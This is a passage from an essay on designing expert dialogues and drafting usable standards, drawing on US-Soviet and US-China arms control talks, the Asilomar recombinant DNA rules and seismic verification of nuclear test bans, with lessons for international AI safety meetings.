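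A long series of meetings needs protection from political crises. In February 1980 the Academy suspended joint seminars with its Soviet counterpart because the Soviet government had exiled the physicist Andrei Sakharov, but it exempted the new arms control initiative. The Chinese series, by contrast, stopped after the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989 and did not resume until October 1991, in Irvine, California.

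Conveners of a series of meetings also have to decide how many participants to replace each time. Returning participants know the rules and trust each other more. Newcomers widen the network and bring expertise that may suddenly be needed. Guest and colleagues leave the mix to the organiser. For drafting, it seems safer to keep the two or three people who write the text and rotate the rest, since a new writer tends to reopen points that the group has settled.

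### Rules for the room

Most informal channels use some version of the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute where it began. As IAPS describes it, participants may use what they learn but may not reveal who said it. An engineer can then admit that her country's chamber test is unreliable without being publicly named. The rule also stops people from judging a proposal by who made it, but it prevents anyone outside the meeting from holding a speaker to account.

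CISAC went further and agreed with its partners that there would be no communiqués, joint statements or public reports. But Panofsky told the Chinese that he kept American officials "fully informed", and the 1986 minutes, stamped "privileged", identify the speaker of almost every remark. Guest and colleagues think hiding the list of participants from governments is neither possible nor desirable. They are undecided about hiding it from the public, and suggest naming only participants who would benefit from publicity. A convener should tell participants plainly who will read the notes.

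The 1986 minutes show that some participants used their freedom to speak in a personal capacity more than others. Panofsky asked whether the Soviet position was to ban all cruise missiles of a certain kind or only nuclear-armed ones. Kokoshin, a Soviet participant, answered that he personally would ban the whole class, so the Americans learned that a well-placed expert could imagine a simpler treaty. When the subject turned to chemical weapons, Ustinov, another Soviet participant, mostly restated his government's January proposal.

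The phrase has limits, as a top-secret decision from December 1980 shows. The Communist Party's leadership approved the first talks with the Americans and told the Soviet Academy to submit the delegation's membership and instructions for confirmation, according to the translation in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016). A convener can't prevent this, but it helps to ask speakers to say when they are giving an official position, and to make sure everyone knows how little influence some participants have at home. Otherwise, other participants may feel deceived when someone's employer does the opposite of what he recommended.

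The agenda should come from both sides. In 1986 CISAC merged the two delegations' lists into five items, from deep cuts in nuclear weapons to the military balance in Europe, and each delegation supplied a chair. The chairs, or a neutral facilitator, also have to keep participants from misunderstanding each other. Jones once ran a meeting where each group believed that its own side's politics were messy and the other side's orderly, so each waited for the other to act first. The deadlock broke after he pointed this out.

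Most conveners prepare too little for language differences. Technical meetings need interpreters who know the subject as well as the languages, and such interpreters are scarce. Some AI safety terms differ slightly in meaning between English and Chinese, so participants can agree to a sentence and mean different things by it. CISAC and its Chinese partners published a two-way glossary of nuclear security terms in 2008, and the Academies later set up a committee for a cybersecurity glossary. Writing a glossary is also a good first exercise for a drafting group, and it adds little work because any standard includes definitions.

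The rule on publication matters most to a group that wants a government to adopt its text. CISAC's ban on joint statements encouraged frank talk, but it also left the two sides without a document to hand over together. CISAC publishes its own studies separately. Before the first session, a drafting group should decide who keeps the text, whether every participant must consent to its release, and whether those who disagree may attach a note. The IAPS paper favours a short public summary where participants agree to one, partly because it shows each country that experts in the other share its worries. The paper also reports that Paul Berg, who organised Asilomar, thought inviting journalists had kept the conference's recommendations from looking like the product of a secret meeting.

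### Topics, leaks and other ways to do harm

Guest and colleagues list three ways in which a meeting on AI safety could backfire. Hearing how powerful AI might become may make participants want more of it sooner, a reaction the authors have seen several times. A badly run meeting could also harm participants if critics at home accuse them of consorting with a rival or running a private foreign policy. President Johnson's administration kept away from Pugwash because it feared such accusations. Finally, experts might pass on knowledge of how to build more capable systems. The authors consider this risk small because a researcher who wants to share such knowledge can already publish it.

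Their remedies are mostly about topics. They would keep the discussion on accidents, which threaten everyone, and spend little time on military uses. As material for discussion they offer a plan in which governments license the training of the most capable models, require safety tests before release, and keep track of large clusters of AI chips. They also cite a survey in which Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts what leading AI developers should do. Five measures each won agreement from 98 per cent:

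- assessing risks before release
- testing for dangerous capabilities
- bringing in outside auditors
- restricting how people can use a model after release
- hiring outsiders to attack the model and find its weaknesses.

The survey described these measures in general terms, which may explain some of the agreement, and it seems to have reached only Western experts. A meeting could show whether Chinese experts also agree, and whether any experts still agree once a measure such as "outside auditors" is written out as detailed requirements.

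*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) covers in more detail what experts can discuss without leaking sensitive knowledge. It separates knowledge of how to build a dangerous system from knowledge of how far a country has got, because a government may want to protect either. Discussing some safety methods risks spreading the first kind. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it easier to control and therefore more useful to whoever owns it. Methods for detecting abnormal behaviour carry less risk, as do lessons from running audits or applying national rules. The paper does not cover the risk that attending a meeting exposes people to ordinary espionage.

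That chance is real, since an Academy panel found in 1982 that the Soviets had sometimes given visiting scientists information-gathering assignments under the wider exchange programme. But experts can make a precise argument without revealing much. In October 1988, for example, Hu Side argued that a treaty limiting nuclear tests to 10 kilotons would have little value because the first stage of a hydrogen bomb, which was the main problem for designers, usually yields less than that. He proposed that the superpowers instead cut their tests to between one and three a year.

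### What the Academy committee produced

Both sides kept coming back, which is some evidence that they found the talks useful. The clearest results are in China. Zhu assigned more people to arms control studies before the Irvine meeting, helped make arms control physics a branch of applied physics and had students trained in it. Richard Garwin, CISAC's longest-serving member, says the committee also convened the first meeting of Chinese and American nuclear laboratory and forensic experts. The meeting helped start a programme in which the two countries' laboratories worked together on securing nuclear material. The programme ended in 1999, amid accusations in the United States that China had stolen nuclear secrets.

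Larger claims about the talks' influence are harder to check. Panofsky believed the talks had probably helped persuade China to give up its right to peaceful nuclear explosions (the use of nuclear bombs for civil engineering). He Zuoxiu, a Chinese physicist who had defended such explosions, did change his mind, but he attributed this to worries about radioactive pollution, not to anything Panofsky said. Garwin lists China's signing of the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 among the talks' achievements. Wang thinks the talks probably had some influence but points out that the Chinese archives are mostly closed. When a Chinese scientist asked Panofsky in 1988 whether CISAC's advice influenced government decisions, he said he couldn't be certain.

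A convener should also expect participants to use what they learn for their own country's purposes. When the United States proposed a full test ban in 1992, Zhu and his colleagues used their knowledge of arms control in a way CISAC had not intended, persuading their government to speed up its remaining nuclear tests. China announced a moratorium in July 1996, hours after the last one. Zhu and his colleagues might well have done the same without ever meeting an American.

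### How set-up errors show

A poor choice of people or rules often shows within two or three meetings, while there is still time to correct it.

The list of participants is the easiest thing to check. If the same people come every time, the convener should check whether their discussion is progressing. It is a good sign if they are working through a fourth draft, but if the notes of the third meeting are much the same as those of the first, the group needs new members or a narrower question.

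A group without a technical writer tends to agree on principles and leave the wording to the convener's staff. For example, the engineers might all agree that heaters should be "safe in normal indoor use", and a junior employee would later have to decide how long the test runs. The convener can find out early whether the group has a writer by asking at the first meeting for the name of the person who will write the test section.

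Statements without numbers are normal at the start, as May observed in Beijing, but they become worrying once people know each other. Participants may lack permission to give figures, in which case the convener has to go to whoever can grant it. Or nobody in the room may have measured anything, in which case the group needs different people.

Leaving out affected parties is the most damaging mistake, because they usually object after the text is finished. Before drafting starts, the convener can list everyone who would have to change what they do if a government adopted the rule, and either invite them or send them an early draft. Official negotiators make the same mistake. In 1958 scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain met in Geneva to work out how to police a ban on nuclear tests, and in 1963 their governments banned tests in the atmosphere. China had taken no part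 and had not yet tested a bomb. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, asked Zhu for a report on the treaty, which Zhu called "a big scam" because the countries that wrote it had already done the tests they were forbidding. In 1964 China tested its first bomb, in the atmosphere.

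## Writing a draft that officials can use

Experts can agree in a meeting without producing rules that an official can apply. The official will face cases the experts never discussed, and can't consult them about each one. Writers of treaties and standards have several ways to deal with this. Most of them appear in the safety rules for genetic engineering that biologists, and then the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), wrote between 1974 and 1976.

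### Drafting devices

The gas heater draft treats every heater alike. It could instead sort heaters into risk tiers, each with its own safeguards: a printed warning for the smallest, a batch test for ordinary ones, and a batch test plus an automatic shut-off for the largest. This would reserve the most expensive safeguards for the most dangerous heaters. Tiers also make agreement easier, because engineers who disagree about which tier a camping heater belongs in may still accept the tiers themselves, and a later committee can move the camping heater without rewriting the rest.

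The draft then needs a measurable trigger, such as "above 3 kilowatts", to determine which tier applies. A manufacturer and an inspector will interpret a word like "large" differently. AI companies' capability thresholds serve the same purpose, though a model's abilities are much harder to measure than a heater's output. A precise trigger also invites avoidance, since manufacturers can sell 2.9-kilowatt heaters to stay below it.

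When the group can't agree, it can print both versions in square brackets, as treaty negotiators do. If the draft has both 30 and 50 parts per million in brackets, an official can see exactly what choice remains. She may not notice there is a choice if the group writes "an appropriately low level" instead.

Details that will go out of date, such as the size of the test chamber, belong in a technical annex, which a smaller body can amend without reopening the main rule. The limit on carbon monoxide belongs in the main rule, because otherwise whoever controls the annex could weaken the rule without any minister noticing.

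The heater draft has a review date, but it still needs to state whether the rule lapses if nobody carries out the review. It should also name a body to interpret the text. Someone will eventually ask whether a tent counts as a room, and without such a body each ministry will give its own answer.

### A letter and a voluntary pause

By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA from two different organisms and join the pieces into "recombinant" DNA. They attached a foreign fragment to a vector (a virus or small loop of bacterial DNA) that could carry it into a host cell. The host was usually the bacterium *E. coli*, which copied the new DNA every time it divided.

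In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, to object to his plans for SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Donald Fredrickson, who ran NIH during the dispute that followed, writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that Pollack was alarmed that Berg might put the virus's genes into a bacterium that grows in the human gut. Nobody knew whether such a bacterium could make people ill.

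In 1973 biologists at a research conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. The Academy formed a committee under Berg, and its members published a letter in *Science* in July 1974. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, they asked scientists to put off two types of experiment: giving bacteria types of resistance genes they didn't already have, and linking animal virus genes to plasmids, the loops of bacterial DNA used as vectors. They also asked scientists to think carefully before linking other animal DNA to plasmids.

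The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) describes the letter's other requests. Berg's committee wanted an international meeting early in 1975 and asked the NIH director to set up an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. The pause would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or developed ways to stop the molecules from spreading.

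The short letter already had a defined scope, a condition for ending the pause and a named recipient for the eventual rules. NIH set up its committee on 7 October 1974, more than four months before the international meeting.

### The Asilomar meeting

The meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) records 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The organisers did not seek official government representatives, but the Academy sponsored the meeting, and the National Science Foundation and the National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, funded it.

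Much of the drafting happened before the meeting. Working groups of four to six people dealt with plasmids, animal viruses and DNA from higher organisms. Each group met once or twice to choose speakers and write working papers, and the organisers encouraged the groups to include recommendations on the hazards in their papers. During the meeting, participants used their free time for extra workshops on designing safer bacteria and vectors.

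The organisers wrote a provisional statement at the end of the third day. In the final session, which ended at noon the next day, participants debated it section by section and voted on the amended wording by a show of hands. Nearly everyone accepted that most of the research could resume if scientists built adequate containment into every experiment. They disagreed more about how risky particular experiments were.

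The participants then let the organisers rewrite the text to reflect the votes and any comments sent in afterwards. They had never discussed one section of the overnight draft, on monitoring compliance. The organisers removed it, partly because it mainly concerned American institutions, and gave the Academy a separate outline of how monitoring might work.

The Academy approved the summary in May, and *Science* published it on 6 June. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk and matched each tier to a set of safeguards. Berg and colleagues admitted that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and suggested yearly workshops to revise them. They also listed experiments that nobody should do yet, including cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin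 genes, and growing more than 10 litres of any culture that could make harmful products.

The 10-litre limit is a good measurable trigger. Most of the other boundaries required judgement, such as whether an organism had "significant potential" to cause disease. The statement contained no brackets or vote counts, so an official couldn't tell which risk ratings the participants had disputed. It also didn't name a body to interpret it. Berg and colleagues left each scientist to decide whether an experiment needed more protection than they suggested, and they offered the document as a guide until national bodies wrote their own codes.

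### From four tiers to two scales

Talbot recounts in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that NIH's advisory committee first met the day after Asilomar. The committee proposed that NIH use the Asilomar recommendations until it could write something more specific, and NIH agreed.

The detailed version took sixteen months. A subcommittee under David Hogness, who had signed the 1974 letter, wrote a draft, and the full committee amended it in July 1975. Many scientists sent in criticisms, mostly that the rules were too lax, so a second subcommittee under Elizabeth Kutter revised the text. In December the members worked from an edition that set the three versions side by side, line by line, and voted on each item. Like brackets, this layout let everyone see what was in dispute. Fredrickson then held a public meeting, sent the committee further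 questions, and released the guidelines on 23 June 1976.

The biggest design change was to rate the laboratory and the bacterium separately, where Asilomar had used a single tier for both. NIH defined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3, for *E. coli* and the vectors it carried. Biological containment means using bacteria and vectors that can barely survive outside a laboratory. In *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977), Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist and one of the five Asilomar organisers, explains how the two scales worked together.

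| Asilomar tier and its main safeguards | NIH physical level | Nearest NIH biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal: no eating, drinking or smoking; laboratory coats; prompt disinfection | P1: standard microbiological practice on open benches | EK1: the laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12 with existing vectors |
| Low: no pipetting by mouth; limited access; safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | P2: access limited during experiments; cabinets for work that makes a lot of aerosol | EK1, although Asilomar wanted safer strains as they appeared |
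| Moderate: gloves; lower air pressure than outside; bacteria and vectors with impaired growth outside the laboratory | P3: controlled entry; air flowing inwards; all open-vessel work in cabinets | EK2: weakened strains that have passed laboratory tests |
| High: air locks; showers; treatment of exhaust air and waste; rigorously tested bacteria and vectors | P4: an isolated facility with airtight cabinets and attached gloves | EK3: EK2 strains that have also passed tests in animals and other environments |

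NIH described its physical levels as corresponding to the four risk tiers. The biological levels in the right-hand column match the tiers less closely, because NIH chose a biological level separately for each type of experiment. With two scales, NIH could let a scientist compensate for a simpler laboratory by using a weaker bacterium.

NIH also wrote conditions for moving between levels. A scientist who wanted to clone random fragments of bird DNA needed P3 and EK2. If she first purified a single fragment to at least 99 per cent of the DNA by weight, and had evidence that it contained no harmful genes, she could go down one step on either scale, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. She and a reviewer could check the 99 per cent figure, but deciding that genes were harmless still took judgement.

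To define dangerous organisms, NIH pointed to an existing classification from the Center for Disease Control, which was similar to an annex because specialists elsewhere maintained it. To handle interpretation, NIH required universities to set up their own biohazard committees to certify laboratories, and NIH reviewers checked each scientist's assessment. The NIH director certified EK2 and EK3 strains on the advisory committee's recommendation. NIH also promised to review the guidelines at least once a year.

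Britain wrote its own guidelines at about the same time. Singer thought the two sets were similar but hard to compare precisely, because each defined its containment levels differently. The British definitions were somewhat stricter at the lower levels and less strict at the top, and the British banned no experiment outright. Experts who want two governments to have the same rule therefore have to agree on what each level requires as well as on the number of levels.

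### What happened to two kinds of experiment

In a "shotgun" experiment, biologists cut up an organism's whole DNA and cloned the fragments without knowing what each contained. Primate DNA worried them most, because it might include viruses that could infect people. At Asilomar they agreed to allow shotgun experiments with primate DNA in a moderate-risk laboratory, using bacteria and vectors that grew poorly outside it. NIH tightened this to physical containment level P3 with biological containment level EK3, or P4 with EK2.

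In practice this rule came close to a ban. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 strain for certification, so the only option was P4 with EK2, and few P4 laboratories existed. NIH made an exception for DNA from embryos, which was less likely to carry viruses, and allowed it at P3 with EK2. Drafters should at least know when they are writing a safeguard that nobody can yet meet, and so should the officials who receive the draft.

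By contrast, NIH loosened the 10-litre limit. It kept the number but applied it only to DNA "known" to make harmful products, while the Asilomar text had covered DNA able to make potentially harmful ones. The advisory committee could also grant exceptions for work of direct benefit to society. NIH later approved drug companies' plans to produce insulin, growth hormone and interferon in larger volumes, and in 1980 it issued separate containment advice for large-scale work.

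The general relaxation began in June 1977, when experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded from the evidence that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. NIH published a proposed revision, held hearings and sent a 136-page document to more than 2,500 people. The revised guidelines of December 1978 lowered most containment levels and exempted some experiments. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* highlights the easing of rules for *E. coli*, the host that most of the shotgun rules covered.

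NIH also wrote a procedure for changing the guidelines. Anyone could propose a change. NIH published the proposal for comment at least 30 days before a committee meeting, the committee voted in public, and an official then decided. NIH amended the guidelines about every three months until at least August 1982, the latest revision Talbot lists. Amendments were this frequent partly because the early drafters had deliberately set the levels high and expected to lower them.

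When it released its 1976 guidelines, the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 1976) said they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. This is mostly true, but officials seem to have exaggerated at least one difference. In NIH's draft impact statement, they wrote that Asilomar would have allowed a scientist to put a segment of SV40 that doesn't cause cancer into an *E. coli* plasmid with only minimal containment. But the published Asilomar text called for a moderate-risk laboratory. For a cloned segment with no harmful genes, NIH required the equivalent laboratory, P3, and added a requirement for a weakened *E. coli* strain.

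### Why NIH could act quickly, and whom it couldn't bind

NIH paid for most of the research, so it didn't need a new law to enforce the guidelines. It could make them a condition of its grants and contracts and cut off funding to anyone who broke them. It sent the guidelines to about 25,000 grantees and contractors. Many of the scientists also wanted common rules. The advisory committee existed because they had asked for it, and it included people who had worked on the problem from the start.

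Fredrickson preferred guidelines to legislation because scientists would accept them more readily and NIH could revise them more easily. Under him, NIH issued the guidelines before completing the environmental review that federal law normally requires first, arguing that a delay would make the escape of a dangerous organism more likely. The environmental group Friends of the Earth sued over this decision.

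The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH couldn't both fund most of this research and regulate it without a conflict of interest. He had a point, since the grants that gave NIH its power over scientists also gave it a reason to want the work to continue. Opening the committee to outsiders was a partial remedy. The committee began as 14 scientists, added a professor of government and a bioethicist in 1976, and grew in 1978 to 25 voting members. At least six of these had to know about matters such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

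A standard enforced through grant conditions doesn't bind people who work without grants. At first the guidelines bound only NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors. The Congressional Research Service (1982) records that other federal agencies later agreed to require compliance from the researchers they funded. Federal law still left private companies free to ignore the guidelines. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a floor vote in either chamber.

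Some states and towns made the guidelines compulsory, and from 1980 companies could register with NIH voluntarily. By 1983, according to Talbot, 51 had registered their safety committees. The National Library of Medicine, however, says that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies compelled the few private laboratories then in the field to comply. Agencies may have pressured particular companies, but Congress never extended the guidelines to private research as a whole.

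### What the scientists left out

Critics have long complained that the scientists reduced a question about what society should permit to one about laboratory safety. The scientists were familiar with the wider question. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where Berg lectured on his work and about eighty people stayed up until midnight discussing the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering, in a session meant to cover its political and social implications. At Asilomar, ethics and law shared one of the five items on the programme, and NIH counted four lawyers among those present.

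NIH later acknowledged that the guidelines, and the discussions that led to them, had concentrated on safety. The scientists' defenders can argue that safety was urgent and that these experts were able to address it. Laboratory workers faced the greatest risk of infection, and experiments were waiting to restart. Changing human heredity was not yet possible, and NIH officials thought it needed broad discussion in other forums. A meeting that tried to settle the ethics of genetic engineering in less than four days would probably have produced no containment rules.

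The choice of participants is harder to defend. The organisers limited attendance to people doing or planning such experiments, relevant experts, and others the session chairs chose. Journalists could report on the meeting, but nobody represented the people living near the laboratories. Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist, remembered that some basic questions "could only be dealt with in great disorder, or not confronted at all".

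The public argument came afterwards and lasted about five years. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT while a local board studied the issue. None of the board's members, who included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The scientists could take this as approval of their rules, but it also suggests they had less to fear from including the public than they may have thought. Fredrickson had doubts about adding lay members to the NIH committee in 1978 but later decided they had eased the tension.

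On weapons, the defenders could point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting. In July a lawyer at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency answered a legal question raised by David Baltimore, one of the organisers, writing to him that the convention already prohibited making biological weapons with recombinant DNA. The answer did nothing to enforce the ban, and the Soviet Union, which had joined the convention, was secretly running a large biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering.

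These arguments returned in 2025, the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar. The editorial *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares Asilomar, organised by individual scientists, with the convention, organised by states. *Money and murder*, a Center for Genetics and Society essay on the meeting's "dark side", still credits the participants with biosafety rules that remain in force in the United States and have influenced others worldwide. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) opens with Berg reluctant to say whether he regretted raising the alarm, given the public outcry and threats of regulation that followed.

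The safety record makes his doubts, if he had them, easier to understand. Talbot reported in 1983 that scientists had made millions of recombinant clones without demonstrating any actual hazard, and the National Library of Medicine knew of no new epidemic pathogen after three decades. The guidelines may be part of the reason, but the experts had probably overestimated the danger they studied most closely. They spent far less time on deliberate misuse, and the published Asilomar statement doesn't mention weapons. A drafting group that leaves such a subject out can say so in its scope section and name the body it thinks should take it up.

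## Testing a draft by joint measurement

The biologists who wrote the recombinant DNA rules later loosened them because of evidence that most of their field accepted. Governments that distrust each other seldom have evidence they all accept. When the two heater laboratories got different readings, they found the cause because each showed the other where it had put its sensor. If one had refused, officials in each country would have believed their own laboratory, and rewording the draft would not have settled the disagreement.

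American and Soviet experts had this problem with underground nuclear tests for more than thirty years. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. Whoever polices a test ban must detect the seismic waves, work out where they started and decide whether a bomb caused them. If the treaty sets a size limit, they must also estimate the yield, or energy released, in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). Experts could write a rule for each step fairly quickly, but getting both governments to believe the numbers in it took much longer.

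### Seven weeks in Geneva

The effort began officially in the spring of 1958, after the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with Nikita Khrushchev to sponsor a meeting of scientists, as the National Security Archive recounts. This Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. In *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (a comprehensive test ban treaty, which covers every kind of test), the seismologist Paul Richards and a Pentagon official show that the Americans had come to find out whether a ban was feasible, while the Soviets thought the experts were settling the details of a ban that would certainly follow (Richards and Zavales, 1996).

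The experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton American test in Nevada the year before. The Soviet delegation proposed a world network of 100 to 110 control posts and thought that existing earthquake stations could monitor underground tests. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events the size of a one-kiloton explosion would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, proposed a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, plus ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more.

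Both sides accepted Penney's network. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining 10 per cent of events, which the Soviets put at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. The experts could not agree on what should trigger a visit. The Western delegations wanted one for every suspicious event, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

The agreement on numbers lasted less than five months. In January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that, based on new tests in Nevada, Penney's network would be reliable only down to about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year might look like a five-kiloton explosion. The Soviets refused to consider the new data because the Americans had not used the seismometers that the Conference had specified.

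The Soviets could raise this objection, which sounds like an excuse, only because the Americans had collected the data alone. Some of their other criticisms were better. Fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded the two most useful explosions were calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. The Americans had also averaged in readings from a zone roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres away, where seismic waves arrive weakly, which made the explosions look smaller. A second group of experts met late in 1959 to resolve the matter. They could not write a joint statement, so they attached three national annexes to a report of their proceedings.

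Later research exposed flaws in both the Conference's detection method and its American critics' estimates. By the early 1970s seismologists had found that almost all earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China could be distinguished from a five-kiloton explosion, whereas Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 a year could not. The Conference's method assumed that an explosion always pushes the ground up first, while an earthquake makes it drop first at some stations. This worked poorly because background noise often hides the first movement on real recordings. Seismologists worked out a much better method in the early 1960s, too late to affect the negotiations. It compares waves that travel through the deep Earth with waves that travel along the surface, which explosions produce only weakly.

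A nuclear explosion in effect tested one draft rule. In February 1960 the Soviets proposed that inspectors could visit a suspicious event only if stations had located it within an area of 200 square kilometres, and not at all if it was more than 60 kilometres deep. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device, Gnome, in New Mexico salt. Its true position was outside the 200-square-kilometre area indicated by the seismic data, and its depth was about 350 metres, not the roughly 130 kilometres calculated from the same data. Under the Soviet rule, everyone would have had to classify the explosion as an earthquake.

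### Black boxes and the number of inspections

In 1958 Western experts worried that a host country could falsify its stations' records by switching a few wires. At the Pugwash conference in London in 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested using sealed, automatic recording stations, which were soon nicknamed "black boxes". The Federation of American Scientists, a group that campaigned on nuclear policy, described the plan in its March 1963 newsletter as a set of unmanned stations in areas with many earthquakes, with sealed recording equipment under some kind of outside supervision.

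The idea moved from an informal channel to formal negotiation unusually fast. In November 1962 the Soviet Union formally proposed automatic stations, and a few weeks later it suggested three sites and offered to let international personnel help install them. But the two sides wanted the stations for different purposes. The Soviets offered them as a replacement for foreign-supervised posts and for inspections. Joseph Godber, a British minister, gave the Western view to Parliament in December, saying that unmanned stations could help to detect and sometimes identify events but could not identify all of them, so some inspection would still be necessary (Hansard, 1962).

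The argument then narrowed to the number of inspections. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviets offered three a year in August 1960, against an American figure of 20, and withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev again offered two or three. President Kennedy asked for eight to ten, and in March 1963 The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that the Americans had come down to seven. The two sides bargained separately over the number of black boxes on Soviet territory, but the figures were the same. When private talks ended on 31 January 1963, the Americans thought they might manage with seven boxes, while the Soviets would accept three.

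By August 1962 American research suggested that only 10 to 15 unidentified events above magnitude 4.75 would occur in the Soviet Union each year. Three inspections a year would have covered 20 to 30 per cent of them, and seven about 50 to 70 per cent. In 1960 American officials had thought that inspecting 30 per cent would be enough to deter cheating, so by that standard the Soviet offer of three was close to adequate. However, they had since dropped the 4.75 threshold and wanted to ban smaller explosions too, which would have left many more events to explain. Neither side could determine from seismic records how high the chance of catching a cheat needed to be.

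Kennedy also doubted that he could get a complete ban through the Senate, even with an agreed number of inspections. In July 1963 he sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to seek one but accept less if necessary. Frank Press, the only seismologist in the American delegation, asked to meet his Soviet colleagues, but the hosts replied that all of them were unavailable. The treaty that followed banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, and included no system of verification. Governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

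Richards and Zavales estimate that Penney's network, which nobody built, would have monitored explosions about ten times smaller than the United States demanded in 1963. The Geneva experts had designed a good network from one explosion, but they had no way to prove it was good. When the Americans later changed their estimates, there were no measurements that both governments had helped make.

### What magnitude 6.1 means

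In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Each country now had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic magnitude, using a formula of this kind:

m = a + b log₁₀(Y)

Here m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b is the amount by which magnitude rises when the yield grows tenfold. Seismologists find a and b by recording explosions of known yield. They can then calculate yield from magnitude using Y = 10^((m − a)/b).

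The constants depend on the test site. Richards and Zavales give published values of 3.92 and 0.81 for Nevada, and 4.45 and 0.75 for the main part of the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. For an explosion of magnitude 6.1, the Semipalatinsk formula gives (6.1 − 4.45)/0.75 = 2.2, and 10 to the power of 2.2 is about 160 kilotons. The Nevada formula gives (6.1 − 3.92)/0.81, or about 2.69, which corresponds to about 490 kilotons. Using the Nevada constants for a Semipalatinsk test could therefore make an explosion within 10 kilotons of the limit look like a clear violation.

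| Magnitude | Yield on the Nevada formula | Yield on the Semipalatinsk formula |
|---|---|---|
| 4.75 | 11 kilotons | 2.5 kilotons |
| 5.68 | 149 kilotons | 44 kilotons |
| 6.08 | 464 kilotons | 149 kilotons |
| 6.10 | 491 kilotons | 158 kilotons |

In 1960 the two governments came close to a treaty banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, the value in the top row. American experts took that magnitude to mean about 20 kilotons. The treaty would have set the same magnitude limit for both countries, but at the site the Soviet Union later developed, that limit would have allowed explosions less than a quarter as large as those allowed in Nevada.

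The cause is geological. According to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, hot and perhaps partly molten rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the cold, solid rock beneath Semipalatinsk transmits it well. American scientists had a clear warning of this in 1965, when they exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

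Seismologists therefore knew that they had to subtract something from Soviet magnitudes, but they argued about how much. The two formulas differ by 0.40 at 150 kilotons, and the Office of Technology Assessment gives a range of 0.3 to 0.4. But the Semipalatinsk constants above date from 1992. Evernden and Marsh (1987) noted that the United States had published enough yields to establish the Nevada relationship. The Soviet Union, however, had announced very few of its own.

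The Senate hesitated to approve the treaty partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough. The treaty provided for an exchange of yields from past tests that would have allowed calibration and might have reassured senators, but the exchange would happen only after ratification. Even then, as the Office of Technology Assessment noted, the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields that the other reported.

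### An accusation built on a correction

The American military began reporting Soviet tests above the 150-kiloton limit soon after it took effect in 1976. According to *The Politics of Verification* (Van der Vink and Paine, 1993), a scientific panel advising the Air Force monitoring service agreed in 1977 that the service's yield estimates needed a correction for geology. But the panel recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet explosion.

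Subtracting only 0.2, half of 0.40, from magnitude 6.1 and applying the Nevada formula with the published constants gives an estimate of about 280 kilotons for an explosion of about 160. The government's constants were classified, so outsiders could not repeat its calculation exactly. From 1981 until 1990 the executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

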